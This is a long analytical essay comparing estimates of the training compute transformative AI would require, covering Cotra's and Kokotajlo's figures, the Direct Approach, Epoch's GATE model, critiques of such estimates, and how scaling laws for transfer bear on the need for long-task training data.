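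Some readers accepted that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough but didn't see why this should make them more confident in 1e29. Kokotajlo answered with the example of someone who has no idea whether a bridge will need a hundred tons of steel or a billion. If they learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should drop the highest guesses and give more weight to all the lower ones, not just those close to 450,000. He also thought that anyone who saw an 80% chance that a trillionfold increase in compute would be enough should see at least a 25% chance for a millionfold increase, because otherwise they would be claiming to know very precisely where the threshold lies.

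The bridge analogy works for someone who knows nothing else about bridges. But a forecaster might think that 1e29 could be enough only if models turn out to transfer skills from short tasks to long ones unusually well. That forecaster would learn almost nothing about transfer from finding out that a vast evolutionary search would succeed at 1e35, so the probability of 1e29 should hardly change. The argument about precision is better, but it supports a wide distribution more than a low median. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written reports on the brain's computation and on AI risk, gave 65% to a trillionfold increase and 25% to a millionfold one. Kokotajlo said this wasn't crazy, and guessed it implied a median about ten orders of magnitude above GPT-3, or 3e33.

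### Where 3e29 comes from

Kokotajlo appears never to have published a derivation of 3e29. When he gave the number to readers of Davidson's model, he said only that he'd had Cotra's framework in mind. His other writing contains three clues to how he got it.

A requirement of 3e29 FLOP is about a million times GPT-3's training compute, or six orders of magnitude more. In a discussion of the 2021 post, Kokotajlo said that the first six orders of magnitude above GPT-3 should get about as much probability as the next six. He gave 90% to all twelve, which implies about a 45% chance that the requirement is 3e29 FLOP or less, and a median only slightly higher.

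In a footnote, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* also estimates, from the trends at the time, that language models would surpass humans at predicting text at about 1e29. The post also includes an estimate of 1e30 from the writer Gwern Branwen. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, got about 1e27 for human-level error rates on certain language benchmarks if recent progress continued, and about 1e30 for one of those benchmarks if it slowed. A model could predict the next word better than people do without being transformative, so this point is at most a rough marker.

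The remaining clue is the arithmetic above, in which training a brain-sized model mostly on one-second data points takes 2e29 FLOP. But that example dates from 2023, two years after Kokotajlo settled on his median, so at best it shows that his median is consistent with his later reasoning.

Kokotajlo's weights on Cotra's hypotheses don't fully explain his figure of 3e29. In the earlier exchange, he put 50% on short horizons, 20% on medium and 10% on long, where Cotra had 20%, 30% and 15%. But her median for short horizons is 1e31, so changing only the weights would give a result closer to 1e31 than to 3e29. He must also have expected a smaller model, less data or both. His figure is best read as a considered judgement that the requirement is probably within about a million times GPT-3's training compute.

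### How far Cotra came round

Cotra revised her timelines in 2022, and by the 2023 dialogue she had accepted much of Kokotajlo's case, including his doubts about the brain and his view of long tasks. In 2019 and 2020, she had seen language models with short horizons plus some tinkering as one of a few possible routes, alongside a more intensive meta-learning stage. She now considered them the default, which she said was the biggest adjustment in her update. She also thought Kokotajlo had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast the field would move.

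Kokotajlo was surprised, because he thought Cotra had mainly changed her mind about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do everything. She said the two changes were hard to separate. She had expected long-horizon training mainly because of the need for efficient learning. If a model only has to speed up machine learning research, developers can train it directly on that work, and learning unfamiliar skills matters less. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which is born with good instincts for catching salmon but wouldn't quickly learn a different trade.

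So part of her revision is about which system comes first, and it leaves her original argument about efficient learning largely unchanged. Anyone who still thinks the first transformative system must be able to learn any job as quickly as a person has less reason to accept the revision.

Cotra still expected transformative AI to need more scale than Kokotajlo did, for two reasons. The first was in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn something new from the text in front of it, without further training. GPT-3's in-context learning had never impressed her. Given a few examples of English sentences translated into French, it could translate the next one, but it already knew both languages and had only worked out that the task was translation. GPT-4 was much better and could learn the rules of a new party game, but she still thought it was well below human level. Developers could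 compensate by having a model reason aloud about the lessons of its experience and store them in an external memory, but she expected this to take extra work or scale.

Her second reason was that models behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She compared this problem to the one self-driving cars had faced. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare situations, and handling those had taken much bigger models and a lot of tinkering.

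Kokotajlo thought systems could make errors as long as they noticed them and recovered. He granted that companies had been slower to turn language models into products than he'd expected, but he thought this would push the date back by a few years without changing the training requirement very much. To Cotra, the slow arrival of products suggested that getting a system to work in practice is usually harder than it looks, which made her doubt that four years would be enough.

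They agreed in the end that their views were qualitatively similar but quantitatively different, and for at least one kind of system the quantitative difference had become small. Kokotajlo said he didn't see a gap of four orders of magnitude in training compute between GPT-4 and something like a remote OpenAI engineer working at ten times human speed. Cotra replied, tentatively, that four sounded roughly right to her. Four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 is 2e29 physical FLOP. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency each year since 2020, that would be about 1e30 in 2020 FLOP, which is a few times Kokotajlo's old median and a million times less than the 1e36 that Davidson had published earlier that year.

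The remark was offhand and about an engineer, and automating 99% of remote jobs would presumably take more compute. But it makes Cotra's 2020 distribution a poor guide to what she believed three years later, and Davidson's median is based on that distribution.

Around the start of 2025, Cotra said in comments on the dialogue that her timelines had become substantially shorter. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. In late 2023 and early 2024 she had funded new benchmarks of tasks that take experts between fifteen minutes and a few hours, expecting models to master them in two to three years. They seemed on course to do it in half that time. But she had also expected a useful assistant for booking flights and restaurants to arrive before models could do hour-long coding tasks, and it hadn't. If it had, she wrote, her timelines would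 have been the same as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo said that his views had barely changed. Agents had advanced faster than he expected, but big new models were arriving more slowly, apparently because developers were running short of pretraining data. He had expected that problem about one model generation later. Neither of them gave a new figure for the training requirement, but a data shortage is especially a problem for his route. At three or four words per second, 100 trillion seconds of pretraining comes to several hundred trillion words, more than a thousand times the amount used to train GPT-3. In his 2021 post, he had assumed that developers would use the world's audio and video as well as its text.

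## Estimates in between, and the view that no such number can be found

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about horizon length, which nobody has found a good way to measure. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), who both worked at Epoch AI, proposed a method that needs neither horizon lengths nor comparisons with the brain. Barnett called it the Direct Approach because it starts from measurements of how well language models predict text. It gives an upper bound on the training compute required, which forecasters then have to turn into an estimate.

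### How long a judge needs to spot a model

Suppose a model writes mathematics papers that nobody can tell apart from those of human mathematicians. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that such a model must be at least as competent as the mathematicians, because any weakness would show up somewhere in the papers. But a model can be competent without passing for human, just as a Go program can beat everyone and still play in a recognisably inhuman way. Developers may therefore not need a model that imitates people this closely, so the compute estimate is an upper bound.

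Imitating human output perfectly would take infinite compute, so the estimate is based on how much of a model's output an expert would have to see, on average, before being confident that it didn't come from a person. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 chess moves to tell, the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games are shorter than that.

The calculation goes as follows:

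1. A scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study predicts the model's loss, which is how much the next token of real text surprises it on average. The law is Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that DeepMind fitted to its experiments. E is the surprise that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the model's shortfall, and they shrink as compute grows.
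2. The shortfall is also the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it. The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence token by token, and stops on reaching a set level of confidence. Halving the shortfall doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.
3. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown" factor.
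4. The forecaster decides how long a text the model must be able to write without being caught, and the scaling law gives the compute at which it can.

For the last two inputs, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from their colleagues at Epoch. The 15th to 85th percentile ranges are 9.85 to 289 for the slowdown and 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length. The implied medians are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, or 16,000 words, which is longer than most scientific papers.

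With those medians, the model's shortfall can be at most 0.0045 per token. An ideal judge needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% confident. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, but the judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the end is 80% of that, or 1.76. A judge who is 53 times slower needs about 94, which is 0.0045 per token over 21,000 tokens.

Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP to train and had a shortfall of about 0.24, so the same judge would catch it after about 400 tokens. The shortfall has to become 54 times smaller. By DeepMind's constants, ten times more compute reduces it by only 30%, so this takes another eleven orders of magnitude of compute, for a total of about 1e35 FLOP.

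Because the shortfall shrinks so slowly, the result is very sensitive to both guesses. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute requirement by about three million, which is also the gap between Kokotajlo's number and Davidson's. The table gives the results in FLOP for the low, middle and high values of each input.

| Slowdown | 3,129 tokens | 21,000 tokens | 141,714 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
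| 9.85 | 3e34 | 7e39 | 2e45 |
| 53 | 4e29 | 1e35 | 3e40 |
| 289 | 7e24 | 2e30 | 5e35 |

A forecaster who thinks 3,000 tokens is long enough gets almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure, and one who assumes a longer text and a slower judge gets close to Davidson's. The lowest value in the table is already ruled out, because GPT-4 was trained with more compute than that without being transformative. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 1e28 to 1e42, which is no narrower than Cotra's.

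Barnett and Besiroglu called the estimate "highly speculative" and saw testability as the method's main advantage. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it, which would measure the slowdown. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go, where they know how much compute mastery took, to learn what length to require. Barnett and Besiroglu thought experiments could narrow the range by several orders of magnitude.

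The scaling law is another source of error. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Epoch later found inconsistencies in the Chinchilla law and that correcting them makes the forecast dates earlier. With the constants that Epoch's researchers published in 2024 after refitting DeepMind's data, the example above gives about 3e32 FLOP instead of 1e35. For either estimate to be right, the law has to hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone had tested.

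The result is also doubtful as an upper bound. A judge who picks up only 1/53 of the available evidence could miss the one wrong step that invalidates a long proof, and the model would then pass without being competent. Using an ideal judge would avoid this problem but, with the original constants, would raise the requirement for 21,000 tokens to about 2e46 FLOP, which is too high to be informative.

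### From an upper bound to 1e32

Barnett gave his own estimate a few months later, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. DeepMind had fitted its scaling law to general internet text, and he thought the more complex writing that matters for automation might be harder to learn, so he suggested adding roughly two orders of magnitude. With that adjustment, he thought less than about 1e35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to train a model that is roughly indistinguishable from a person over texts longer than the average scientific manuscript.

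But his median for transformative AI was about 1e32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. In a discussion of the article, he explained that he had moved the original distribution down by a few orders of magnitude because it was an upper bound, but he didn't derive the size of the reduction.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has an explicit rule for this. It multiplies each value's distance above 1e25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 1e35 is ten orders of magnitude above 1e25, so it becomes roughly 1e32, which is Barnett's median. The fraction is also a judgement. Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models like today's remained the dominant approach.

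Barnett's definition of transformative AI is close to Cotra's. He counts AI as transformative in the first year that world output, or world energy use, is more than 30% above its previous peak, or that fewer than a billion people remain alive. His compute requirement is the size of the largest training run in the year before, assuming nobody deliberately delays it. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, 1e32 FLOP in 2023 is about 8e32 in 2020 FLOP, which is close to halfway between Kokotajlo's 3e29 and Davidson's 1e36 in orders of magnitude.

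One commenter objected that this was still far too high because imitating people is a very inefficient way to train a powerful system. Developers have other methods and will presumably switch to whatever works better. The commenter read the published distribution as peaking about ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4 and thought four was more reasonable, which would put the requirement around 1e29 FLOP.

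Barnett replied that the published distribution wasn't his overall view, and that his median of 1e32 already took the objection into account. He added that he was counting effective compute. By that measure, he thought GPT-4 might be three orders of magnitude above GPT-3. That would put 1e32 only a little more than two further jumps that size away, which seemed reasonable to him.

This answers the charge that he had mistaken an upper bound for an estimate, but it doesn't settle how large the reduction should be. Barnett took off about three orders of magnitude and the commenter about six. The Direct Approach gives no reason to prefer either figure, because its scaling law describes only imitation and can't be used to work out how much less compute another method might need.

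### The requirement in Epoch's GATE model

Two years later, Epoch used a much higher figure in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. Its default requirement for automating all tasks is 1e36.5 FLOP, or about 3e36. Users can choose any value between 1e33 and 1e41. Epoch describes the default as a "rough central estimate" from Cotra's 2020 report and bases the range on her distribution.

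*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that Davidson's model and GATE both got their requirement from Cotra's method, so GATE's default adds no independent support for Davidson's 1e36. GATE's figure is well above the midpoint of Cotra's probabilities, roughly 3e34, and Epoch doesn't explain why.

The difference is larger when the estimates use the same base year. GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025, not 2020, and Epoch appears to have used Cotra's number without converting it. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year from 2020 to 2025, GATE's default would be about 1e38 in 2020 FLOP, a hundred times Davidson's median.

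GATE's lower limit prevents users from entering several serious estimates, including the medians of Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, Kokotajlo's number, and the median that Barnett had published at Epoch itself.

Part of the difference between Barnett's figure and GATE's may come from their endpoints. In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this share begins to rise only when the largest training run reaches about 3e30 FLOP. It then grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100% at 3e36. At 1e32, AI could do about a third of all tasks. Barnett's endpoint only requires world output to grow by 30% in a year. That might happen well before AI can do every task, although GATE assumes that the tasks AI can't do limit growth in the rest of the economy.

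### Whether averaging guesses gives any information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejects attempts to estimate how much compute a transformative system would need. He argues that nobody knows how such a system would work, so guesses about its training compute have no connection to the real figure, and averaging several guesses doesn't change that. He made this case against Cotra's report in a fictional dialogue, in which one character keeps pressing him to be less confident and spread his probability more widely.

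The history of such forecasts gives him some support. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

Cotra draws the opposite lesson from Moravec. In the dialogue that Habryka moderated, she said that he was "looking super good right now". She thought that almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would get interesting had worked from the growth of computing power. In her view, someone with no evidence could reasonably have thought it equally likely that AI would improve steadily with compute or that it would stay unimpressive until somebody had a deep insight, but what has happened since should move them strongly towards the first view.

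This is a good reason to think that compute matters, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell how much is enough. Moravec could be right that AI would become impressive once computers approached the scale of the brain and still be wrong about the date by decades. The same evidence fits a requirement of 1e29 FLOP or 1e36 FLOP.

Scott Alexander defended Cotra's estimate in his 2026 retrospective, though he thought she had badly misjudged the rate of algorithmic progress. He argued that it didn't matter much whether her more extreme hypotheses were sensible, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. The hypothesis he considered most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average, so using it alone would barely change her forecast.

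A rejoinder on LessWrong disputed this by looking at when rough estimates work. People can often estimate something they have never looked up, such as the number of car dealerships in the United States, by multiplying several guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But this works only if every guess is fairly close, because a single guess wrong by a factor of a million makes the answer wrong by about the same factor, even if the others are good.

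Averaging has similar limits. It makes sense when several methods measure the same thing with some random error, or when someone is unsure which of a few known possibilities is true. Cotra's hypotheses are of the second kind, so averaging them helps only if she had a reliable way to generate them. The critic thought the evolution hypothesis, in which nematode worms do most of the computing, suggested that she had no such method. The critic compared her, with admitted exaggeration, to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but whose worst case is the return of Christ and whose best case is the arrival of aliens. Such extremes would make the forecast hard to trust even if they cancelled out.

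The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who used evolution as a loose upper limit and gave it a low weight. Including a figure that is probably too high is a reasonable way to find where the distribution ends. But the point about large errors does apply to her formula, because her range for the horizon is so wide. If, as Alexander argues in her defence, the extremes cancel out and the medium-horizon hypothesis determines the result, then the forecast rests on a horizon of hours to days, the assumption Kokotajlo rejects.

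Kokotajlo recalls going through the spreadsheet from Cotra's report, changing each parameter to the value he thought was right, and getting a median date of about 2030 where she had 2050. One critic asked why forecasters don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same model can produce either date. Kokotajlo answered that in his case working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe and that intuition still played a central role in his forecasts, but said the model helped him express and refine it.

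An earlier critique reached a similar verdict without Yudkowsky's hostility. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the report's distribution becomes later and wider after some appropriate corrections, and then barely reduces the uncertainty that many readers had before 2020. Its author still found the report useful because others could build their own models on it. That seems right, because Cotra's framework shows which assumptions matter and by how much. Evidence about the horizon, however, has to come from elsewhere.

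Yudkowsky also objects that a new method can change what a given amount of compute can achieve. The LessWrong critic's example was test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to reason before it answers. It brought rapid progress without a matching increase in training compute. A commenter replied that its effect is limited, because letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

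As a rough default, GATE assumes that using 100 times more computation to run a model can replace 10 times more in training, up to a limit of 100,000 times more when running it. That reduces the training requirement by at most two and a half orders of magnitude, which is large but less than half of the gap between 3e29 and 1e36 FLOP. A discovery that worked differently could do more, and no estimate based on existing methods can rule one out.

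### Erdil's even odds

Ege Erdil accepts more of the method than Yudkowsky does but trusts it less than Cotra or Kokotajlo do. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. He considered that fairly high for one class of models in such an uncertain field. He said that if he were sure the approach was basically right, he would roughly agree with Cotra about when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Her median estimate was thirteen years away.

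His own median was forty years because of the other 50%, the chance that the compute models are wrong. If scaling up compute doesn't lead to transformative AI, he sees no other clear path to it, though large advances in software might be enough, which he finds much less convincing. In that case, he would expect AI to take about as long as other technologies that seem possible but nobody has a concrete plan for building. For example, if he gave AI an 80% chance of doing those jobs within forty years when the compute models are right and a 20% chance when they are wrong, the two would average to 50%, and his median would be forty years.

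Erdil's forecast is much later than Cotra's even though he doesn't dispute her compute requirement. His 50% covers more possibilities than the 10% she set aside for requirements above her evolution figure, because a model like Davidson's could also be wrong about how compute turns into useful abilities or how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

He also gave a more general reason for caution. He is sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions and of his own ability to judge them, so he moves only part of the way towards what they imply. He compared this to a gambler who bets less than their own calculations recommend because the calculations may be wrong. Kokotajlo thought this caution was a worse guide than building models and arguing about them. In 2020 he had looked at about half a dozen alternatives to Cotra's approach, including surveys of AI researchers, stock prices and long-run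 trends in economic growth, and they seemed worse by comparison the more he thought about them.

Cotra replied to Erdil that "compute scaling" covers several paths. She and Kokotajlo were picturing agents built from language models, but a developer with enough compute could also try to simulate evolution, and there are many messier possibilities in between. She thought Erdil should either consider these paths separately or give the whole category a probability above 50%. This is a fair point about whether scaling can produce transformative AI, but it gives much less support to a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon. If language models aren't enough, the remaining paths probably need far more compute, which would still lead to Erdil's later dates.

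## How much long-task data is needed once a model is pretrained

Cotra's formula uses a single number for the horizon, but a real training run mixes tasks of many lengths. A StarCraft player uses reflexes every second, tactics a few times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model can learn grammar from neighbouring words, but it needs much longer stretches of text to learn to keep the characters in a novel consistent. The effective horizon is an average over all these lengths, so it depends on how much of the training has to be on long tasks.

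### Three pictures of the mixture

Cotra had heard three views on how much long-task data a pretrained model needs. One, essentially Kokotajlo's, is that almost all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next, where feedback is constant. On this view, prediction gives the model concepts that carry over to other skills, so it needs only a little fine-tuning to learn them.

Another possibility is that a fixed share of the data must be long, perhaps 1% or 10%, mainly for meta-learning. The long tasks then take almost all the compute. A forecaster can also make this assumption unintentionally by spreading the data evenly over timescales from one second to 32 years, which seems neutral but gives an average length of three and a half years.

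Cotra's genome hypothesis can be read as a version of this view. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which may limit how much there is to learn over horizons of years. By her formula, a model with that many parameters needs about 20 billion training signals, roughly 1/30,000 of what her brain-scale model needs. She was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. The hypothesis also implied that a model that learned video games as fast as a person would have cost only two or three million dollars to train in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

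The remaining view is a compromise in which skills learned on short tasks help only partly with longer ones. Cotra modelled it with ten timescales, each ten times longer than the one before, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). A fraction q of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of what is left goes to ten-second tasks, and so on, with whatever remains going to billion-second tasks.

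If q is 80%, then 80% of the data points last one second, 16% last ten seconds, 3.2% last a hundred seconds, and only about one in two million lasts a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 20%, more than an eighth of the data points last a billion seconds and the average is about 4.4 years.

Those are Cotra's two examples. The table adds some values around them, with the training compute that her formula gives for her central model.

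| Fraction q | Data points lasting a million seconds or more | Average horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 seconds | 6e31 |
| 80% | 1 in 16,000 | 15 minutes | 6e33 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,400 | 7 hours | 2e35 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 25 days | 1e37 |
| 20% | 1 in 4 | 4.4 years | 9e38 |

The result is so sensitive because each step up makes the tasks ten times longer. At 90%, each step also makes them ten times rarer, so almost every timescale takes the same amount of compute. Short tasks take the largest share of compute above 90%, and the longest tasks do below it, even when they are very rare. At 80%, the one data point in two million that lasts 32 years takes more than half of the compute.

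Kokotajlo's example of one long task per million short data points matches the 90% row. A figure of 70% would require about 3,000 times as much compute, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2020 could have known which figure was right. There is also no particular reason for the fraction to be the same at every timescale.

### Why long tasks might need few examples

Cotra gave several reasons why developers might need very little long-horizon training. One is that human feedback can substitute for a result that arrives much later. Small children mostly act for immediate approval, but adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, which benefit the children over years. Similarly, a developer can reward a model for actions that experts expect to turn out well, or train it to imitate the experts.

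This is especially useful if recognising a good action takes a smaller model than performing one. A modest amount of human judgement can then train a small reward model, which gives the large model as much feedback as it needs. But the people judging must know which actions are good, which seems likely for work people already do well and much less likely for research at the edge of what anyone understands.

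Long decisions also often consist of short steps. Someone who sells a company can explain that the offer was good because it was more than the company was worth, and that the company wasn't worth more because they had no idea how to find more users. Developers could train a model to take steps like these, run it repeatedly in a long chain or a branching search, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network picked without search, then trained the network to pick them.

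Some skills learned on short tasks may generalise to longer ones. A large enough model trained on sums of increasing length will probably learn the rules of arithmetic, since this is the most natural way to get all the sums right, and the rules work for numbers of any length. Cotra expected this to happen to some extent with long tasks, because people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away.

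The reason that fits Kokotajlo's example best is that long-range behaviour may be simple. Cotra imagines an agent that has to control a body with many complicated joints, and that gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move at all is hard, but feedback comes quickly. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 timesteps per example, but the answer is just "keep going left". If N short examples teach it to move and M long ones teach it the direction, the average horizon is

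(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short examples and ten long ones, that comes to 1.1 timesteps.

She thought OpenAI's Dota system might be a real case of this. By her figures, a game takes about 20 minutes, but the system played well after training with a horizon of only about two minutes. It did so largely because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy. This is some evidence that a system can succeed with less long-range skill than the task seems to require, but weaker evidence that long-range skill takes little training to learn, since the system never learned the finer points of strategy. A company with excellent staff and mediocre strategy may also do well, but it's less clear that a research programme would.

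Her last two reasons concern the choice of task. Much of a venture capitalist's work, and some of a lawyer's or doctor's, consists of separate decisions that each take days. A developer may also have to wait years to see how a decision turns out, but the model doesn't have to run during that time, and simulating the consequences should take much less compute than running the model.

Cotra expected developers to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how to exploit all this. She thought they were more likely to be able to reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model didn't make short horizons more likely over time, though she said a more accurate one would. So even if her 2020 distribution was right, the requirement could since have fallen faster than she forecast.

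### What English teaches a model about code

None of these reasons shows how much long-task data a pretrained model needs. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), published about seven months after Cotra's report, comes closest to measuring this. It examines how much pretraining on one kind of data reduces the need for another.

The researchers, at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python. Others trained first on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned on Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. This is the "effective data transferred", D_T, and it followed a simple formula:

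D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters.
- N is the number of parameters.
- For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.
- For models pretrained on text and other code, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is again 0.38.

In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on only 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python. The multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, because ten times more Python raises D_T, the amount of Python that pretraining is worth, by only about half. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T 2.4 times, about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. A developer short of the right data can therefore compensate with a bigger model.

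The formula fits only when fine-tuning data is scarce, meaning no more than a tenth of what would bring the model close to its best possible performance. When data was plentiful, pretraining made small models worse, and these models couldn't catch up with models trained only on Python even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification".

They also tested only prediction, with Python as the only target, and said it was unclear how far the findings would carry over to reinforcement learning. This is the biggest gap for the question about horizons, because a model predicting Python gets feedback on every token, just as it does with English. The experiments measured transfer from one subject to another, not the transfer from short tasks to long ones that Cotra and Kokotajlo disagree about.

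### Shah's calculation

Rohin Shah applied the formula to long tasks anyway. A participant in a later forum discussion, *how do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, credits the calculation to him. He assumed that the constants for text and Python also hold when a model is pretrained on short tasks and fine-tuned on long ones, and he expressed all compute as multiples of the compute needed to train Cotra's central model on short data alone.

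1. The model has 3e14 parameters and needs 1e13 data points to learn the transformative task. Each of these is ten million times longer than a short one, so training on nothing else costs 1e7.
2. Pretraining can replace some of the long data, but not much at this size. Even with all 1e13 long data points, the formula makes pretraining worth only about 1.3e12 more. So Shah makes the model larger, by a factor of c.
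3. A larger model needs c^0.8 times as much pretraining data, and each data point costs c times as much to process. Pretraining therefore costs c^1.8.
4. For transfer to supply the full 1e13 data points, the formula requires about 7.7e17 × c^−2.1 long ones.
5. The total cost is c^1.8 + 7.7e11 × c^−2.1. It is lowest when c is about 1,160, where it comes to about 600,000.

Pretraining thus reduces the multiplier from ten million to about 600,000, a little over one order of magnitude. The model still needs about 2.8e11 long data points, roughly 3% of what it would need without pretraining. Shah had previously guessed that pretraining would save a couple of orders of magnitude, so his timelines hardly changed.

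However, the calculation seems to omit some compute. A model that is 1,160 times larger also takes 1,160 times more compute to run on the long data, but Shah includes this factor only for pretraining. Kokotajlo says in *how do scaling laws work for fine tuning* that fine-tuning still takes six operations per parameter for every data point. With the factor included, the long-data term becomes 7.7e11 × c^−1.1, and the lowest total is about 45 million, which is several times worse than not pretraining. The developer would do better to keep the model at its original size, where transfer saves only about an eighth of the compute.

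Shah's figure of 1e13 data points is also much lower than the 6.5e14 that Cotra's formula gives for a model this size. Using the higher figure removes the saving even without the correction.

Taken at face value, the transfer formula gives almost no support to the idea that pretraining greatly reduces the amount of long-task data needed. But Shah warned against taking it at face value. He saw no reason to expect the constants for a transformative task to match those for Python, and thought that different constants could change the conclusion wildly. He also doubted that the formula holds for models so large, and had other reasons for favouring short and medium horizons.

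His warning about the constants can be checked by substituting those for models pretrained on text and other code. The corrected total drops from 45 million to about 4 million, and the model needs only about 400 million long data points, which is not far from Kokotajlo's 100 million. Under this formula, needing so few long data points requires a model about 3,500 times larger than Cotra's, so most of the compute goes to pretraining.

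### Why Kokotajlo's share is so much smaller

Shah's 3% is a share of the long data that the model would have needed without pretraining, while Kokotajlo's one in a million is a share of all the training data. Shah's enlarged model is also trained on about 2.8e15 short data points, so only about one in 10,000 of its data points is long. Kokotajlo's share is a hundred times smaller than that.

The bigger difference is that Kokotajlo's example doesn't rely on a larger model. In it, 100 million long tasks are enough for a model that would otherwise need about 100 trillion, so pretraining has to make each long task as useful as a million would be without it. For a brain-sized model with 3e13 parameters, the transfer formula gives a multiplier of about 700 with the constants for text, and about 1,600 with those for text and other code. Both are smaller than the required million by a factor of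 at least 600.

Most of this gap comes from Shah and Kokotajlo's disagreement about how much a model must learn from long tasks. Shah requires the model to end up as good as if it had learned from 1e13 long examples. Kokotajlo supposes that pretraining has already taught the model nearly everything it needs, and that what remains is simple, like Cotra's agent learning to keep going left. If he is right, a pretrained model doesn't need the equivalent of that many long examples, and the formula overstates the compute required by starting from that target.

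One argument for his position comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned only about a thousandth of a pretrained model's parameters. One question in the forum discussion was whether this is like training a model a thousand times smaller, which would need about a thousand times fewer steps. Shah guessed that it mostly is, at least roughly. He considered this largely irrelevant to timelines, because a developer still has to pay for pretraining and the models in those experiments weren't very strong. He thought someone could probably reconcile the result with the earlier transfer laws, but that it might take about a hundred hours of working through the details.

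The first objection doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's figure, which already includes all the compute used in pretraining. The second is more serious, since a weak model may need few examples only because it isn't learning much. Even a thousandfold reduction is far short of a millionfold one. Kokotajlo's figure could still be right, but only if the long-range part of the work is simpler than any of these results show.

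### Later work on transfer

Transfer depends on how similar the two kinds of data are. Pretraining on English, for example, helps a model most with German, less with Spanish, and least with Chinese. So there is no single pair of exponents to put into a calculation like Shah's.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, fitted to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

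Loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no amount of training could remove. The exponents α and β are not the same as before, and G, the transfer gap, is new. As pretraining data grows, the term with p shrinks towards zero but G stays. Once that term is close to zero, only more fine-tuning data can improve the model much.

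If the gap between predicting text and doing months of work is close to zero, enough pretraining can replace almost all the long tasks, as Kokotajlo expects. If the gap is large, developers will need a lot of long-task data however much they pretrain, which is closer to the view that a fixed share of the data must come from long tasks. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues doesn't include a minimum amount of data that pretraining can't replace, so it may be too optimistic about what a very large model can do with little data.

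The 2024 formula can't simply replace theirs in Shah's calculation, because it describes a model of one size and his saving comes from making the model bigger. According to the study itself, other formulas might predict the data better. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of model size, pretraining data and fine-tuning data, the three quantities that a better version of the calculation would have to combine.

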